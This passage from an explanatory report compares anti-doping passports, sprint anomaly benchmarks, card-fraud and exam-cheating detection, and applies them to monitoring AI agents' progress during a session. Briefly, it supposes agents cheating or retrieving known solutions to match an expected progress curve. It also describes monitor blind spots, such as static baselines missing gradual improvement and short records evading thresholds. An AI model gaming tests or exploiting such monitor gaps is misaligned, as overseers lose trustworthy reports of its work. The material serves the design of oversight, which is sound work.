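Most of the narrowing comes from the first sample or two, which is encouraging for anyone building a baseline from a short record. It happens here because people differ from one another more than they vary from month to month. Real athletes show a similar pattern. Astolfi, Crettaz von Roten and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables*, took monthly samples from ten elite male cyclists for a year. One cyclist averaged 155 g/L and another 133, each with a standard deviation of 6, so a reading of 150 would have been ordinary for the first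 but unusually high for the second.

Unlike the worked example, the passport's model treats the within-person variation as uncertain and accounts for sex, age, ancestry, type of sport and exposure to altitude. It still assumes that an athlete's readings are independent once the personal average is known. Masillo and colleagues think this assumption may be reasonable for widely spaced samples but expect some dependence in practice.

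The method also needs early samples that are free of doping. If the athlete in the example had been doping from the start and the five samples had averaged 160, the range would be 145 to 173 and a reading of 168 would pass. Small, regular doses are also hard to catch, because they may never push a reading outside the range.

### What follows an unusual reading

The passport has two thresholds. A single reading is atypical if it falls outside the 99% range, which should happen to a healthy athlete at most once in 100 readings. A sequence is atypical if a healthy athlete would produce one that irregular less than once in 1,000 times. The sequence test can catch swings that the single-reading test would miss. In the worked example, readings of 161, 139 and 161 would all fall within the limits, but an athlete whose readings normally vary by 5 would rarely show such wide swings.

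Even at these levels, honest athletes will produce atypical readings because there are so many tests. If the readings are independent, an honest athlete who gives 46 samples has a 37% chance of at least one hemoglobin reading outside the 99% range. Astolfi and colleagues put the worldwide total at more than 30,000 blood samples a year. If nobody doped, about 300 of those would have atypical hemoglobin.

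An atypical reading leads to a review. The unit that manages the passport can ask an expert for an opinion, and if that expert thinks doping is likely, two more examine the record. The experts see the blood values and information such as competition dates and stays at altitude, but not the athlete's name. The agency can pursue the case only if all three independently consider doping likely. The athlete can then offer an explanation, which the experts consider before the agency brings any charge. Experts may also examine a record with a suspicious pattern even if it never crossed a limit.

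A disputed case may go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, an international tribunal in Lausanne. The court's *CAS 2023/A/9731 Tamás Kenderesi v Hungarian Anti-Doping Agency (HUNADO)* describes atypical values as "a necessary but not a sufficient proof of a doping violation". The agency must also present a "doping scenario", a plausible account of how a banned substance or method would have produced those values. Timing can strengthen the scenario. An atypical reading just before a major race counts for more than the same reading in the off-season, much as a DNA match counts for more if the suspect was near the scene of the crime.

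The Court also warns against the common mistake of assuming that doping is probable whenever a reading would be rare in a healthy athlete. Dragčević and colleagues come close to this mistake when they relay a scale on which a probability of 99.8% or more means "practically proved doping". The probability that a flagged athlete has doped also depends on how common doping is, and base rates matter in the same way for AI agents. If an atypical sequence occurs in 0.1% of clean athletes and in half of doped ones, about a third of those flagged have doped when 10 in 10,000 athletes dope, and 83% when 100 in 10,000 do.

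Estimating the true probability also requires knowing how often doped athletes produce atypical readings. Masillo and colleagues report figures for a version of the model that considers hemoglobin and the OFF-score together. It flagged 4.0% to 4.5% of 223 readings from 23 Italian athletes whom they treated as clean, and 85% to 86% of readings taken from court rulings against doped athletes. Atypical readings were therefore about 20 times as common in the doped group, which would make them very informative.

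That ratio is probably too favorable. Masillo and colleagues tried to choose readings that the courts had described as atypical, so a high detection rate is unsurprising. They also measured false alarms on the same clean readings they had used to fit the 95% range, so about 5% of those readings should fall outside it by design. The test compared each reading with what the model expected for a 24-year-old of the same sex, whatever the athlete's real age, rather than with personal limits. None of the men's readings fell outside the range, but 8% to 9% of the women's did. The figures show that many of these doped athletes had unusual blood, but they don't measure how well the passport works.

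### Innocent explanations

Many things besides doping change blood values. Hemoglobin is measured per liter of blood, so it falls when plasma, the liquid part of blood, increases, even if the athlete has lost no red cells. Endurance exercise, heat and altitude can change the amount of plasma. Krumm and Faiss (2021), in *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport*, reviewed 82 studies of such effects. The table compares some of these effects with those of removing and returning blood.

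| Event | Hemoglobin | Reticulocytes | OFF-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week of much heavier training, cyclists | −6% | +15% | −16% |
| Five-day cycling race | −6% | No clear change | −15% |
| 1,600 km foot race | −10% | +63% | Not reported |
| Giving 450 ml of blood | −6% | +57% | −25% |
| Putting the 450 ml back | +6% | −23% | +10% |

A week of hard training lowered hemoglobin by as much as giving almost half a liter of blood, but reticulocytes rose much more after the blood was removed. This second measurement doesn't always settle the question, because runners in the 1,600 km race had an even larger rise in reticulocytes. An expert would need to know about the race, which is why athletes must report recent competition, altitude exposure and blood loss when they give a sample.

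Krumm and Faiss conclude that natural variation is fairly small and that the passport accounts for it well. The study by Astolfi and colleagues supports this. Hard training in the five days before a sample lowered the cyclists' hemoglobin, yet every reading stayed within their personal limits, even for one cyclist who had spent 27 days at high altitude and another who had slept in a low-oxygen tent for 36 nights. But if the false alarm rate were 1%, about 120 samples would still have a 30% chance of including no atypical hemoglobin readings, so the study is too small to confirm a rate that low. Krumm and colleagues found atypical results in other studies of innocent causes, though such results were more common in studies where volunteers had doped.

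### A disputed case

The case before the Court concerned Tamás Kenderesi, a Hungarian swimmer who won an Olympic bronze medal in 2016. His passport contained 46 samples from 2014 to 2022, and the experts based their conclusion on six of them. They later accepted his explanation for one of the six, a sample he gave the day after a documented blood donation.

Two samples from 2017 concerned the experts. In July, shortly before the world championships, his hemoglobin was 141 g/L and his reticulocytes were 1.69%, for an OFF-score of 63. In November, two days before the national championships, they were 162 g/L and 0.42%, for a score of 123. The experts thought the July values could mean he had had blood removed. The November values resembled those seen after a transfusion or after an athlete stops taking EPO.

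Neither sample would have broken the old fixed limits of 175 g/L for hemoglobin and 2% for reticulocytes. Sonkodi, Kováts and colleagues (2024) emphasize this in *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence*. They don't name the athlete, but the details match this case, and Kováts, the swimming federation's doctor, gave evidence for Kenderesi. They argue that the flagged values were well within the normal range for the population and were outliers only according to a mathematical model. They also found genetic variants that they think could have affected the athlete's blood.

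The first argument does not address the purpose of personal limits, which is to flag values that are unusual for the athlete even if they are normal for the population. The reading of 168 in the worked example is one such value. Sonkodi and colleagues also plot hemoglobin and reticulocytes separately, but the November sample was atypical because of its OFF-score, which combines the two and can be unusual even when neither is unusual alone.

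The genetic argument is better in principle. If someone's blood naturally varies more than the model allows, the personal range will be too narrow. In the worked example, raising the within-person standard deviation from 5 to 8 would widen the range after five samples to 127–172, so 168 would be acceptable. But nobody knows whether these variants have this effect, and Sonkodi and colleagues conclude only that they can't rule it out.

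The Court also considered the swimmer's other explanations. He attributed the July reading to an exceptionally hard training camp and to bleeding that he estimated at 150 ml. The experts replied that losing 150 ml would not have had that effect. They also said that heavier training in sports such as cycling lowers the reticulocyte percentage, although the training study in the table above found a 15% rise. They added that any effect would be small and that the limits already allow for it, which holds whether training raises or lowers the percentage. For a sample from 2021, they agreed that a break from training might explain some of the high hemoglobin, but not the high reticulocytes.

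The Court upheld the four-year ban (Swimming World, *Olympic Medalist Tamas Kenderesi Loses Appeal As CAS Confirms Four-Year Doping Ban*). Kenderesi maintains his innocence (SwimSwam, *A Disgrace to Hungary*). He appealed to the Swiss Federal Tribunal, but the grounds Kleiner (2026) lists in *SFT 4A_164/2025, 15 August 2025* concern issues such as jurisdiction and the right to be heard, not the meaning of blood values.

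The Court twice described a low OFF-score as a sign of high hemoglobin and few reticulocytes, but the formula gives a high score for that combination. It also dismissed the swimmer's argument that his hemoglobin was usually low before major races by saying that all the atypical values involved high hemoglobin, although the two July samples, at 141 and 143 g/L, did not. The experts' interpretation doesn't depend on the Court's mistakes, which show that human review can introduce errors as well as correct them.

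Review can also clear an athlete. In March 2025 the Court dismissed an appeal by World Athletics, the sport's governing body, in a passport case against the steeplechase champion Norah Jeruto. Her lawyers at Global Sports Advocates say in *CAS rules in favor of world champion Norah Jeruto* that no athlete had previously won such a case there. If so, either the experts had been very good at choosing cases or athletes had found it very hard to refute them, and the win rate alone can't show which.

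### Performance passports

Athletes dope to get better results, and results are public, so they seem a natural place to look for signs of doping. WADA's testing standard has listed sudden major improvements in performance among the reasons to select an athlete for targeted tests. Krumm and colleagues describe proposals for an "athlete performance passport", which would compare each result with the expected course of the athlete's career.

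This approach has at least one recorded success. *Application of the Athlete's Performance Passport for Doping Control* (Iljukov, Bermon and Schumacher, 2018) describes a runner whose unusual results led to targeted tests, which supplied the evidence of a doping violation. But one case can't show how often the approach would lead testers to an innocent athlete.

*Performance Anomaly Detection in Athletics* (Madukoma and Mitra, 2026) describes a study in which Hopker and colleagues fitted a curve to each athlete's career and measured how far new results departed from it. Among the shot-putters and 100-meter sprinters studied, those with doping sanctions departed further from their curves than those presumed clean. But the two groups could still overlap a great deal, so this difference doesn't show how many dopers such a curve would catch or how many clean athletes it would flag.

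### The 2026 sprint benchmark

Madukoma and Mitra's own comparison of methods is the largest. They collected 1.6 million results from 2010 to 2025 and matched them with public records of doping bans. Their main test covers 381,447 performances in the 100 meters by 31,604 athletes, 25 of whom (0.08%) had been sanctioned. They ran eight methods on the same data and counted an athlete as flagged if at least one performance looked anomalous.

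| Method | What makes a performance anomalous | Athletes flagged | Sanctioned athletes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess performance | Much faster than the athlete's career average | 226 | 2 |
| Bayesian hierarchical | Far from a trend line for the athlete, stabilized by population data | 711 | 4 |
| Isolation Forest | Easy to separate from other results by random splits | 1,854 | 6 |
| XGBoost | Far from the time predicted from race conditions | 53 | 0 |
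| Gaussian copula | Rare combination of time, wind and reaction time | 16 | 0 |
| Interquartile range | Far outside the middle half of the athlete's results | 5 | 0 |
| Median-based score | Far from the athlete's median | 0 | 0 |
| Z-score | More than 3 standard deviations from the athlete's average | 0 | 0 |

Madukoma and Mitra rank the methods by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when precision and the true positive rate are both high. Excess performance scored highest, at 0.016. It found 2 of the 25 sanctioned athletes, a true positive rate of 8%, with a precision of 0.9%. Isolation Forest found 6 of the 25 but flagged more than eight times as many athletes as excess performance did.

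Choosing 226 athletes at random would have found 0.18 sanctioned ones on average, so the best method found about 11 times as many as chance would. Its likelihood ratio was also about 11, because it flagged 8% of sanctioned athletes and 0.7% of the rest. A ratio that high would be useful if it is accurate, but the estimate depends on two athletes. The 95% interval for the true positive rate runs from 1% to 26%, so the likelihood ratio could be from about 1.4 to 37. Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the results also tends to overstate how well it works.

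Even the best methods did poorly at the other distances. The interquartile range method had the highest F1 at 200 meters, 0.095, and the copula method had the highest at 400 meters, 0.050. Neither method found any sanctioned athletes at 100 meters. Each distance had only 25 or 26 sanctioned athletes, so the rankings may be mostly due to luck.

#### A trajectory that is really an average

Madukoma and Mitra describe excess performance as a trajectory method that compares results with an athlete's expected career progression. The simpler version they tested takes the average and standard deviation of all the athlete's results and flags any time more than 2.5 standard deviations faster than the average. They acknowledge that this static baseline ignores career progression, unlike the curves that Hopker and colleagues fitted. The Bayesian method is the only one in the benchmark that fits a personal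 trend, and it flagged 711 athletes and found 4.

A fixed average is a poor way to detect lasting improvement. Suppose an athlete runs at one level for most of a career and then moves to a faster level for a fraction $f$ of all results. Ignoring the variation from race to race, each of the faster results is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

standard deviations from the average. If the faster level lasts for a fifth of the career, this is exactly 2, and the method flags nothing, however large the improvement. It exceeds 2.5 only if the faster level lasts for less than about 14% of the results. The method can therefore notice one astonishing race but not one astonishing year, because a whole year of faster times changes the average and the standard deviation. The blood passport avoids this by setting the limits before the new reading arrives, which is equally possible for a monitor that watches AI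 agents.

Short records create another problem. Among $n$ results, none can be more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from the average of all $n$. With eight results the maximum is 2.47, so an athlete with eight or fewer can never be flagged, however extreme one result is. The median athlete in the data had six to eight competitions.

The same limit makes it hard for the z-score method to flag anyone with a short record, since an athlete needs at least 11 results to exceed 3 standard deviations. But the athletes averaged 12 results each, and the method still flagged no one. Madukoma and Mitra note that it should flag about 0.3% of normally distributed values, which would be over a thousand performances. They explain that athletes' times vary too little to reach the threshold, but this can't be the reason, because the threshold shrinks along with the variation. The implementation may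 be faulty, so the comparison between methods deserves some caution.

#### Missing labels and missing context

Undetected doping makes the measured precision too low. Only athletes with a public ban count as doped, so a flagged athlete who doped and escaped detection counts as a false alarm. Bans can also come two to eight years after the race, so some recent cases will be missing. Nobody knows how many of the 224 athletes counted as false alarms had doped, and the number can't be estimated from the benchmark. If a tenth of them had, the precision would be 11% instead of 0.9%.

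Madukoma and Mitra call all their scores conservative for this reason. That is fair for precision but not necessarily for the true positive rate. If testers target athletes who suddenly improve, as the testing standard has encouraged, banned athletes will be more likely than other dopers to have improved suddenly. A method that looks for sudden improvements would then find a larger share of banned athletes than of all athletes who dope.

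Some flags probably reflect race conditions. Madukoma and Mitra cite estimates that the strongest legal tailwind saves a male sprinter about 0.10 seconds over 100 meters and that an altitude of 2,250 meters saves about 0.19. For a man whose times have a standard deviation of 0.12 seconds, the two combined would be 2.4 standard deviations, almost enough for a flag without any change in the athlete. The benchmark excluded races with illegal wind but did not adjust for altitude.

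In one example, a 200-meter sprinter who typically ran about 20.34 seconds ran 19.73 in 2019. Two methods flagged the race, and the athlete later received a six-year ban. Madukoma and Mitra say that the ban confirms the flag, but a later ban doesn't establish that the athlete had doped for that race. The race would still have been a sensible reason to test the athlete.

They see the system as a way to narrow the search in this sense. In the 100 meters, at least two methods flagged each of about 163 athletes, few enough for experts to examine one by one. They also compare their precision with the 0.8% of ordinary doping tests that come back positive. The similarity means little, because a positive test is evidence of a banned substance, whereas a correct flag in the benchmark means only that the athlete received a ban at some point.

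### Why a fast time is never proof

According to Madukoma and Mitra, the World Anti-Doping Code doesn't let an agency establish a violation from performance data alone. The agency needs biological evidence, such as a banned substance in a sample or an abnormal passport. This is partly because athletes improve for many legitimate reasons, including growing up, better training, new equipment and recovery from injury. Blood values can also change for innocent reasons, but experts can check whether hemoglobin and reticulocytes changed in the particular way that a transfusion or EPO would change them. A faster time has no comparable pattern to distinguish doping from honest training.

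The Hungarian rules that the Court applied, which follow WADA's model, prohibit the use of a banned substance or method and state that its success or failure is "not material". An athlete who dopes breaks the rules even if they run no faster, while improving by half a second without doping is no violation. Better results can therefore only help decide whom to test.

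## How do fraud and exam investigators handle sudden changes?

Banks and testing companies treat a sudden change as a reason to look closer, but they usually want a second kind of evidence before acting. A bank may compare a customer's spending with that of similar customers, and a testing company may examine the handwriting on an answer sheet. The most informative test of this approach was in Chicago, where officials retested classes whose scores had risen sharply. Classes that also had suspicious answers lost much of their gain, while classes with large gains alone kept most or all of it.

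### Spending that changes suddenly

The running total of a customer's card spending, plotted over time, is often close to a straight line. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, recommend investigating when the line suddenly jumps or becomes steeper. Card thieves usually spend as much as possible before the bank blocks the card, so theft tends to produce this pattern. The line resembles an agent's progress curve, but honest agents rarely progress so steadily, so a jump in their progress is less surprising.

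Bolton and Hand developed two methods for judging sudden changes in an account's activity. Break-point analysis compares an account's recent transactions with its earlier ones. For example, a bank could test whether a customer's latest four purchases differ from the previous 20 by more than chance would explain. Each new purchase pushes the oldest one out of the comparison, so the baseline follows gradual changes in the customer's habits. Peer-group analysis compares the account with others that used to behave like it, and raises an alarm if the account stops resembling them.

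The two methods give different results during a holiday season. Suppose a customer normally spends £100 a week, with a standard deviation of £10. The customer's peers also average £100 in a normal week, but they average £205 in the week before Christmas. The standard deviation among the peers is £15 in both weeks.

| Week | Customer's spending | Distance from own past | Distance from peers |
|---|---|---|---|
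| Christmas, ordinary shopping | £210 | 11 standard deviations above | 0.3 above |
| February, stolen card | £210 | 11 above | 7.3 above |
| Christmas, customer who doesn't celebrate | £100 | None | 7 below |

Break-point analysis raises a false alarm over the Christmas shopping because £210 is far above this customer's usual spending. Peer-group analysis doesn't, because everyone else is spending more as well. However, if the bank has set it to flag low spending as well as high, it raises a false alarm over the customer who doesn't celebrate. Only the theft triggers both methods, so a bank that required both alarms would make no mistakes in these three cases. It would still miss a thief who spent £110 at Christmas on the card of someone who doesn't celebrate, because the total of £210 would be normal for the peer group.

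For AI agents, the equivalent of a holiday might be a batch of easy tasks or a new tool that speeds up every session. A monitor would flag many of those sessions if it compared an agent only with its own past, but few if it compared each session with others on the same task.

### Choosing the peers

Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, applied the second method to real card transactions. They summarize an account's recent activity with three numbers: the average amount spent, the number of transactions, and a measure of how varied the types of merchant are. To find an account's peers, they split its history into several periods, calculate the three numbers for each, and choose the accounts whose numbers were closest throughout. Every midnight they calculate how far the account is from its peers:

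$$d = \sqrt{(y-\mu)^T C^{-1} (y-\mu)}$$

The vector $y$ contains the account's three numbers, and $\mu$ contains the peers' averages. The matrix $C$ describes how much each number varies among the peers and how the numbers vary together. With one number, $d$ is the distance in standard deviations used in the table above. With three, $d$ can also detect an unusual combination of ordinary values, much as the OFF-score can in blood measurements.

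Some accounts have no good peers, so Weston and colleagues measure how closely the chosen peers followed the account in the past. They also note that investigators sometimes know the peer group in advance. An employer looking for staff fraud can compare people with the same job, and a health insurer can compare doctors in the same specialty and region. The natural peers of an agent's session are other sessions on the same task.

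Fraud on some of the peers' cards can make another stolen card look less unusual, because it raises the peers' average spending and makes their spending vary more. To limit this, Weston and colleagues exclude the quarter of accounts that deviate most from their own peer groups at that time.

This remedy works only while fraud is fairly rare. In Cursor's audit, described earlier, 63% of the successful sessions had retrieved a known solution. If an employer regards that as cheating, most of the successful peers would be cheats, and removing a quarter of the peers would not be enough. An agent that worked out its own solution might then look anomalous because it took so long.

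### Early alarms and false ones

As in anti-doping, a low base rate means that even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Bolton and Hand give the example of a detector that correctly classifies 99% of both fraudulent and legitimate records. If one record in 1,000 is fraudulent, only about 9% of its flags are correct. They also cite an estimate from 2000 that fraud affected one card transaction in 1,200. At that rate, about 8% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

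Simple thresholds can perform even worse. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and in 1994 they filed more than 10 million reports. According to Bolton and Hand, banks mark only about 0.5% of these reports as suspicious, and a suspicious transaction is not necessarily a crime. Many money launderers also learned to split large sums into deposits below the limit.

For these reasons, Bolton and Hand think statistical analysis alone can seldom establish fraud. They suggest giving each account a suspicion score. Investigators would examine the highest-scoring accounts immediately and in depth, and monitor those with somewhat lower scores at lower cost.

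Precision and the true positive rate also don't measure how quickly a detector catches fraud. A bank that notices a stolen card after one day loses less than a bank that needs a week, although both have detected the theft. Tom Fawcett and Foster Provost account for speed in a framework they call activity monitoring. *Activity Monitoring* (Provost, 2001) presents a version in which the benefit of a correct alarm depends on how soon it comes after the fraud begins, and a false alarm carries a cost. Further alarms about the same fraud may be worth less than the first. Provost also recommends counting false alarms per unit of time, because this rate determines the workload of the people who check them.

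Suppose thieves steal 40 of a bank's cards each month, and each false alarm costs £5 to check. Two detectors catch every theft, so each has a true positive rate of 100%. The quick one takes one day and raises 9,000 false alarms a month, while the slow one takes four days and raises 900.

| Thief's spending per day | Monthly cost, quick detector | Monthly cost, slow detector |
|---|---|---|
| £200 | £8,000 stolen + £45,000 checking = £53,000 | £32,000 + £4,500 = £36,500 |
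| £500 | £20,000 + £45,000 = £65,000 | £80,000 + £4,500 = £84,500 |

The quick detector is cheaper than the slow one if thieves spend more than about £340 a day. Similarly, if an agent could do damage while it works, an early alarm is worth many false ones. If someone will check the agent's work before using it, a monitor can wait until the session ends and use the whole curve.

Waiting also avoids the false alarms that build up over repeated checks, as they do over an athlete's many blood samples. If each of 60 test runs had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest session would have a 45% chance of at least one.

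### Answers that come too fast

Exam investigators can look for suspicious speed within a single test. Computer-based tests record how long each answer takes, and someone who has seen the questions beforehand may answer hard ones correctly within seconds. In 2006 the psychometrician Wim van der Linden proposed a model that predicts how long an answer should take:

$$\ln T_{ij} \sim N\left(\beta_i - \tau_j,\ \frac{1}{\alpha_i^2}\right)$$

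$T_{ij}$ is the time person $j$ spends on question $i$. The question's time intensity, $\beta_i$, is higher for questions that take longer, and $\tau_j$ is higher for people who work faster. The larger $\alpha_i$ is, the less the times vary around the prediction. The model uses the logarithm of the time because response times are usually skewed, with a few answers taking very long.

Time intensity differs from difficulty, since adding up a long column of figures is slow but easy. Investigators therefore need a second model, which estimates the chance of a correct answer from the question's difficulty and the person's ability. A correct answer is most suspicious if it was much faster than the first model predicts and unlikely under the second.

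Suppose a question typically takes 90 seconds and $\alpha_i$ is 2, so the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is 0.5. Someone slightly faster than average, with $\tau_j = 0.2$, would typically take 74 seconds and would finish within 15 seconds only about once in 1,400 attempts. A very fast worker, with $\tau_j = 0.8$, would typically take 40 seconds and would finish within 15 seconds about once in 42 attempts. As with the blood passport, the judgment depends on a personal baseline. But a testing company can estimate a person's speed from the other questions in the same test, so it doesn't need years of earlier results.

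The model also gives a rough estimate of how many cheats such a test could catch. The table assumes $\alpha_i = 2$, a 1% false positive rate, and prior knowledge that makes answers two or three times as fast.

| Questions known in advance | Detected if answers take half the time | Detected if answers take a third of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 45% |
| 4 | 67% | 98% |
| 10 | 98% | Over 99% |

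One fast answer is weak evidence, but several together can be strong. Real rates would probably be lower than the theoretical ones in the table, because the calculation assumes that the investigator knows which questions leaked and exactly how fast the person normally works. It also assumes that the cheat doesn't deliberately wait before answering.

Fast answers can have innocent explanations too. People who are running out of time often guess, and a random guess on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time. Four such guesses in a row would all be right only 0.4% of the time, so guessing becomes an unlikely explanation as a run of fast, correct answers gets longer. Practice is harder to rule out, because a student who has solved many similar problems will be both fast and correct, like the agent that already knew the best published sorting network.

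### The Chicago retest

Some Chicago teachers changed their students' answers or told students what to write, because low scores could put a school on probation. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimate that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of the city's elementary classrooms each year.

Their method looks for unusual gains in scores and for suspicious patterns in the answers. To find the patterns, they first predict each student's answers from past scores and social background. They then look for four signs of interference:

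- many students giving the same answers to a block of consecutive questions;
- answers that are too similar across the whole test;
- answers that are very similar on only a few questions;
- students who get hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

In spring 2002 the head of the city's schools, Arne Duncan, invited the two economists to help choose classrooms for a retest. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports the results for 117 classrooms. Three to four weeks after the original exam, specially trained staff gave the students a different version and kept close control of the answer sheets. The table shows how much the average score had risen from the previous year to the original exam, and how it changed on the retest. A typical student gains about 15 points a year.

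| Why the classroom was chosen | Classrooms | Reading: gain | Reading: retest | Math: gain | Math: retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain and suspicious answers | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers only | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Large gain only | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
| Anonymous tip | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | Not retested | Not retested |
| Random choice, both subjects combined | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

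Math gives the fairest comparison because both groups of classrooms with large gains had improved by almost the same amount, so the size of the gain alone would hardly have distinguished them. On the retest, the classrooms with suspicious answers lost 36% of their gain, compared with 11% for the others. In reading, the suspicious classrooms lost more than half of their gain while the others lost nothing, although the others had gained less to begin with.

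Students might have tried less hard on the retest because it didn't count toward anything. But the randomly chosen classrooms lost only 2.3 points, so lack of effort can't explain most of the decline in the suspicious ones. The averages also don't depend on a few extreme cases. More than 80% of the classrooms with both signs fell by more than seven points in reading, which was the largest fall among the 17 classrooms with large gains alone.

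#### How much the gain itself revealed

Jacob and Levitt also tested how well the answer patterns and the size of the original gain predicted the change on the retest. In their simplest model, which also allowed for grade and subject, the answer patterns explained 46% of the variation. Adding the size of the gain raised this only to 51%. Each extra point of gain predicted a further loss of about a quarter of a point. Among classrooms they hadn't suspected, the size of the gain had almost no effect.

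The Chicago results don't show that a large gain is usually honest. Jacob and Levitt chose the 17 classrooms because their gains were large *and* their answers looked normal, which was evidence of innocence. A large gain that nobody has examined could belong to either group. The numbers of classrooms also don't show how many of the city's large gains came from cheating, because Jacob and Levitt selected each group separately and the city couldn't afford to retest every suspicious classroom. The results therefore don't supply the missing likelihood ratio for a jump, but they do show that evidence of how students got their scores can help separate honest jumps from dishonest ones of the same size.

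A search for large gains would also have missed many cheats. The 21 classrooms with suspicious answers but no large gain had originally improved by close to the city's average, but on the retest they lost almost as many points in math as classrooms with both signs. Jacob and Levitt think that most of their teachers were weak and cheated to hide how little their students had learned. The students' retest scores in reading were only 7.8 points above those of the previous year, about half the normal progress. An AI agent could similarly cheat to keep up with the expected curve after its honest work stalled.

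Of the four patterns, the best predictor of a fall was students getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Classrooms in the top 1% on this measure fell about 10 points more than other classrooms. The difference was only 3 or 4 points for identical blocks of answers, which look more damning. A monitor that tracks only the number of passing tests can't detect this kind of pattern. If an agent's program passes the hardest tests but fails the basic ones they depend on, it may deserve a look even if the total rose slowly.

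For some years before 2002, the city focused its retests on the classrooms with the largest gains. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade that had led to discipline, though this may reflect officials' reluctance to punish teachers as much as the way they chose the classrooms. In 2002, scores in 29 classrooms fell on the retest by more than a year's normal progress. Officials did not treat the retest as final proof, and they also examined erasure marks and visited the schools.

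### Brian Dalton's 410 points

A testing company that questions a sudden improvement also has to decide how to treat the student. Brian Dalton, a high school student in New York, took the SAT college entrance exam in May 1991 and scored 620 on a scale from 400 to 1600. He scored 1030 when he retook it in November, according to the trial court's opinion in *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service of Princeton*.

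The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the exam, reviewed any score increase of more than 350 points. *Dalton v Educational Testing Serv* (New York Court of Appeals, 1995) describes how ETS staff compared the two answer sheets and noticed different handwriting. A document examiner concluded that different people had filled them in. ETS told Dalton that someone else might have taken the November test for him and that it was preparing to cancel the score. He could supply more information, take a free retest, accept cancellation and a refund, let a college that received the score review the matter, or go to arbitration.

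Dalton chose to supply information showing that he had been ill with mononucleosis during the first exam and had taken a preparation course before the second, where his practice results were similar to his new score. A supervisor and two students said he had been in the room in November, and a document examiner hired by his family found that he had filled in both answer sheets. ETS continued to question the score after a second examiner of its own agreed with its first.

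His illness suggested that his first score was too low to be a fair baseline, and his practice results suggested that the second was within his ability. ETS's manual listed medical reports and other test results as relevant in such cases. But several members of the ETS review board testified that proof that he had been in the room was irrelevant and that only a successful retest would settle the matter.

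By five votes to two, the Court ruled that ETS had broken its contract with Dalton. ETS didn't have to prove that he had cheated, because the contract allowed it to cancel a score whenever it had "reason to question" its validity. It also didn't have to check his evidence by interviewing witnesses or investigating further. But ETS had invited him to submit relevant information, so it had to consider what he sent. Its letter had raised the possibility of an impostor, so evidence from witnesses who had seen him at the exam was clearly relevant.

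The two dissenting judges thought that ETS had met this duty by responding to Dalton's evidence: it hired another handwriting expert and sent more samples to the first one. In their view, the board could reasonably decide that his presence in the room did not explain the handwriting. The majority replied that the lower courts had already found that the board failed to evaluate his evidence, and that the Court of Appeals could not reverse a factual finding supported by the record.

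The lower courts had also ordered ETS to release the score, but the Court of Appeals reversed that order. Colleges and other students rely on ETS to vouch for the scores it reports, so the Court would not force it to vouch for one it doubted. ETS had to consider Dalton's evidence in good faith, and if it remained unconvinced, he could still take a retest or go to arbitration. Ponessa (1996) reported in *Court Backs Test-Taker in Suit Against ETS* that both sides claimed victory. Neither the trial court nor the Court of Appeals decided whether Dalton had taken the November test himself.

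## How can an agent's progress be measured during a session?

A half-finished task seldom comes with a ready-made measure of progress. A monitor can count passing tests or completed subgoals, follow a metric such as speed, estimate the agent's chance of eventual success, or record how long the first success takes. None of these works for every task, and the same session can look smooth on one measure and abrupt on another.

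### Share of tests passed

For coding tasks, the simplest measure is the fraction of tests that pass. Each measurement requires one run of the tests, which the monitor can skip if the code hasn't changed. *SWE-MILE* (2026), a method for training coding agents, reuses the earlier results in that case. Agents don't run the tests after every edit, so a monitor that needs regular measurements has to copy the agent's files and run the tests itself.

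Every test counts equally toward the share of tests passed, although one may need a whole new component and another only a corrected spelling. A program that doesn't compile scores zero, however close it is to working. Passing 35 more tests raises the share by 88 percentage points in a suite of 40, but by only about 1 point in a suite of 3,000. *SWE-MILE* avoids the plain pass rate because each test earns less credit in a larger suite.

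### Speed, accuracy and other continuous metrics

If the task is to make a program faster or a model more accurate, a monitor can measure progress directly. It has to repeat the timing or evaluation often enough to separate real changes from noise, which can take a lot of compute for a large model. It also needs a scale, and the choice of scale can affect which step looks like a jump. For example, if every new version of a program halves the running time, the first improvement is the largest in seconds, but all the improvements are the same size on a logarithmic scale.

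| Version | Running time | Time saved | Speedup over version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 ms | | 1 |
| 2 | 50 ms | 50 ms | 2 |
| 3 | 25 ms | 25 ms | 4 |
| 4 | 12.5 ms | 12.5 ms | 8 |
| 5 | 6.25 ms | 6.25 ms | 16 |

The first improvement saves the most time, and the last increases the speedup the most. All four are equal on a logarithmic scale, which is a sensible default if each optimization tends to remove some percentage of the remaining time. The designer should choose the scale before looking at any suspicious sessions.

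### Share of subgoals reached

Many tasks have neither tests nor a natural metric, but someone can list the steps along the way. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, did this for nine kinds of task, including household chores in a text simulation, games and web browsing. Their progress rate after step $t$ is

$$r_t = \max_{0 \le i \le t} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(s_i, g_k)$$

where $K$ is the number of subgoals and $f$ is 1 if the state $s_i$ matches subgoal $g_k$ and 0 otherwise. To put a clean egg in the microwave, the agent must open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises the progress rate from 0 to 0.25.

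A program can check these subgoals with little computation by matching text patterns, but people have to write the subgoals first. Ma and colleagues labeled them by hand and rewrote about 5% of the problems so that each had only one sequence of subgoals. The formula also keeps the best score so far, so the curve never falls. If an agent wrecks its work and then suddenly restores it, the curve stays flat. The progress rate in *AgentQuest* (2024) can fall on some tasks, so it could show both the loss and the recovery. With a single subgoal, that rate becomes all-or-nothing scoring.

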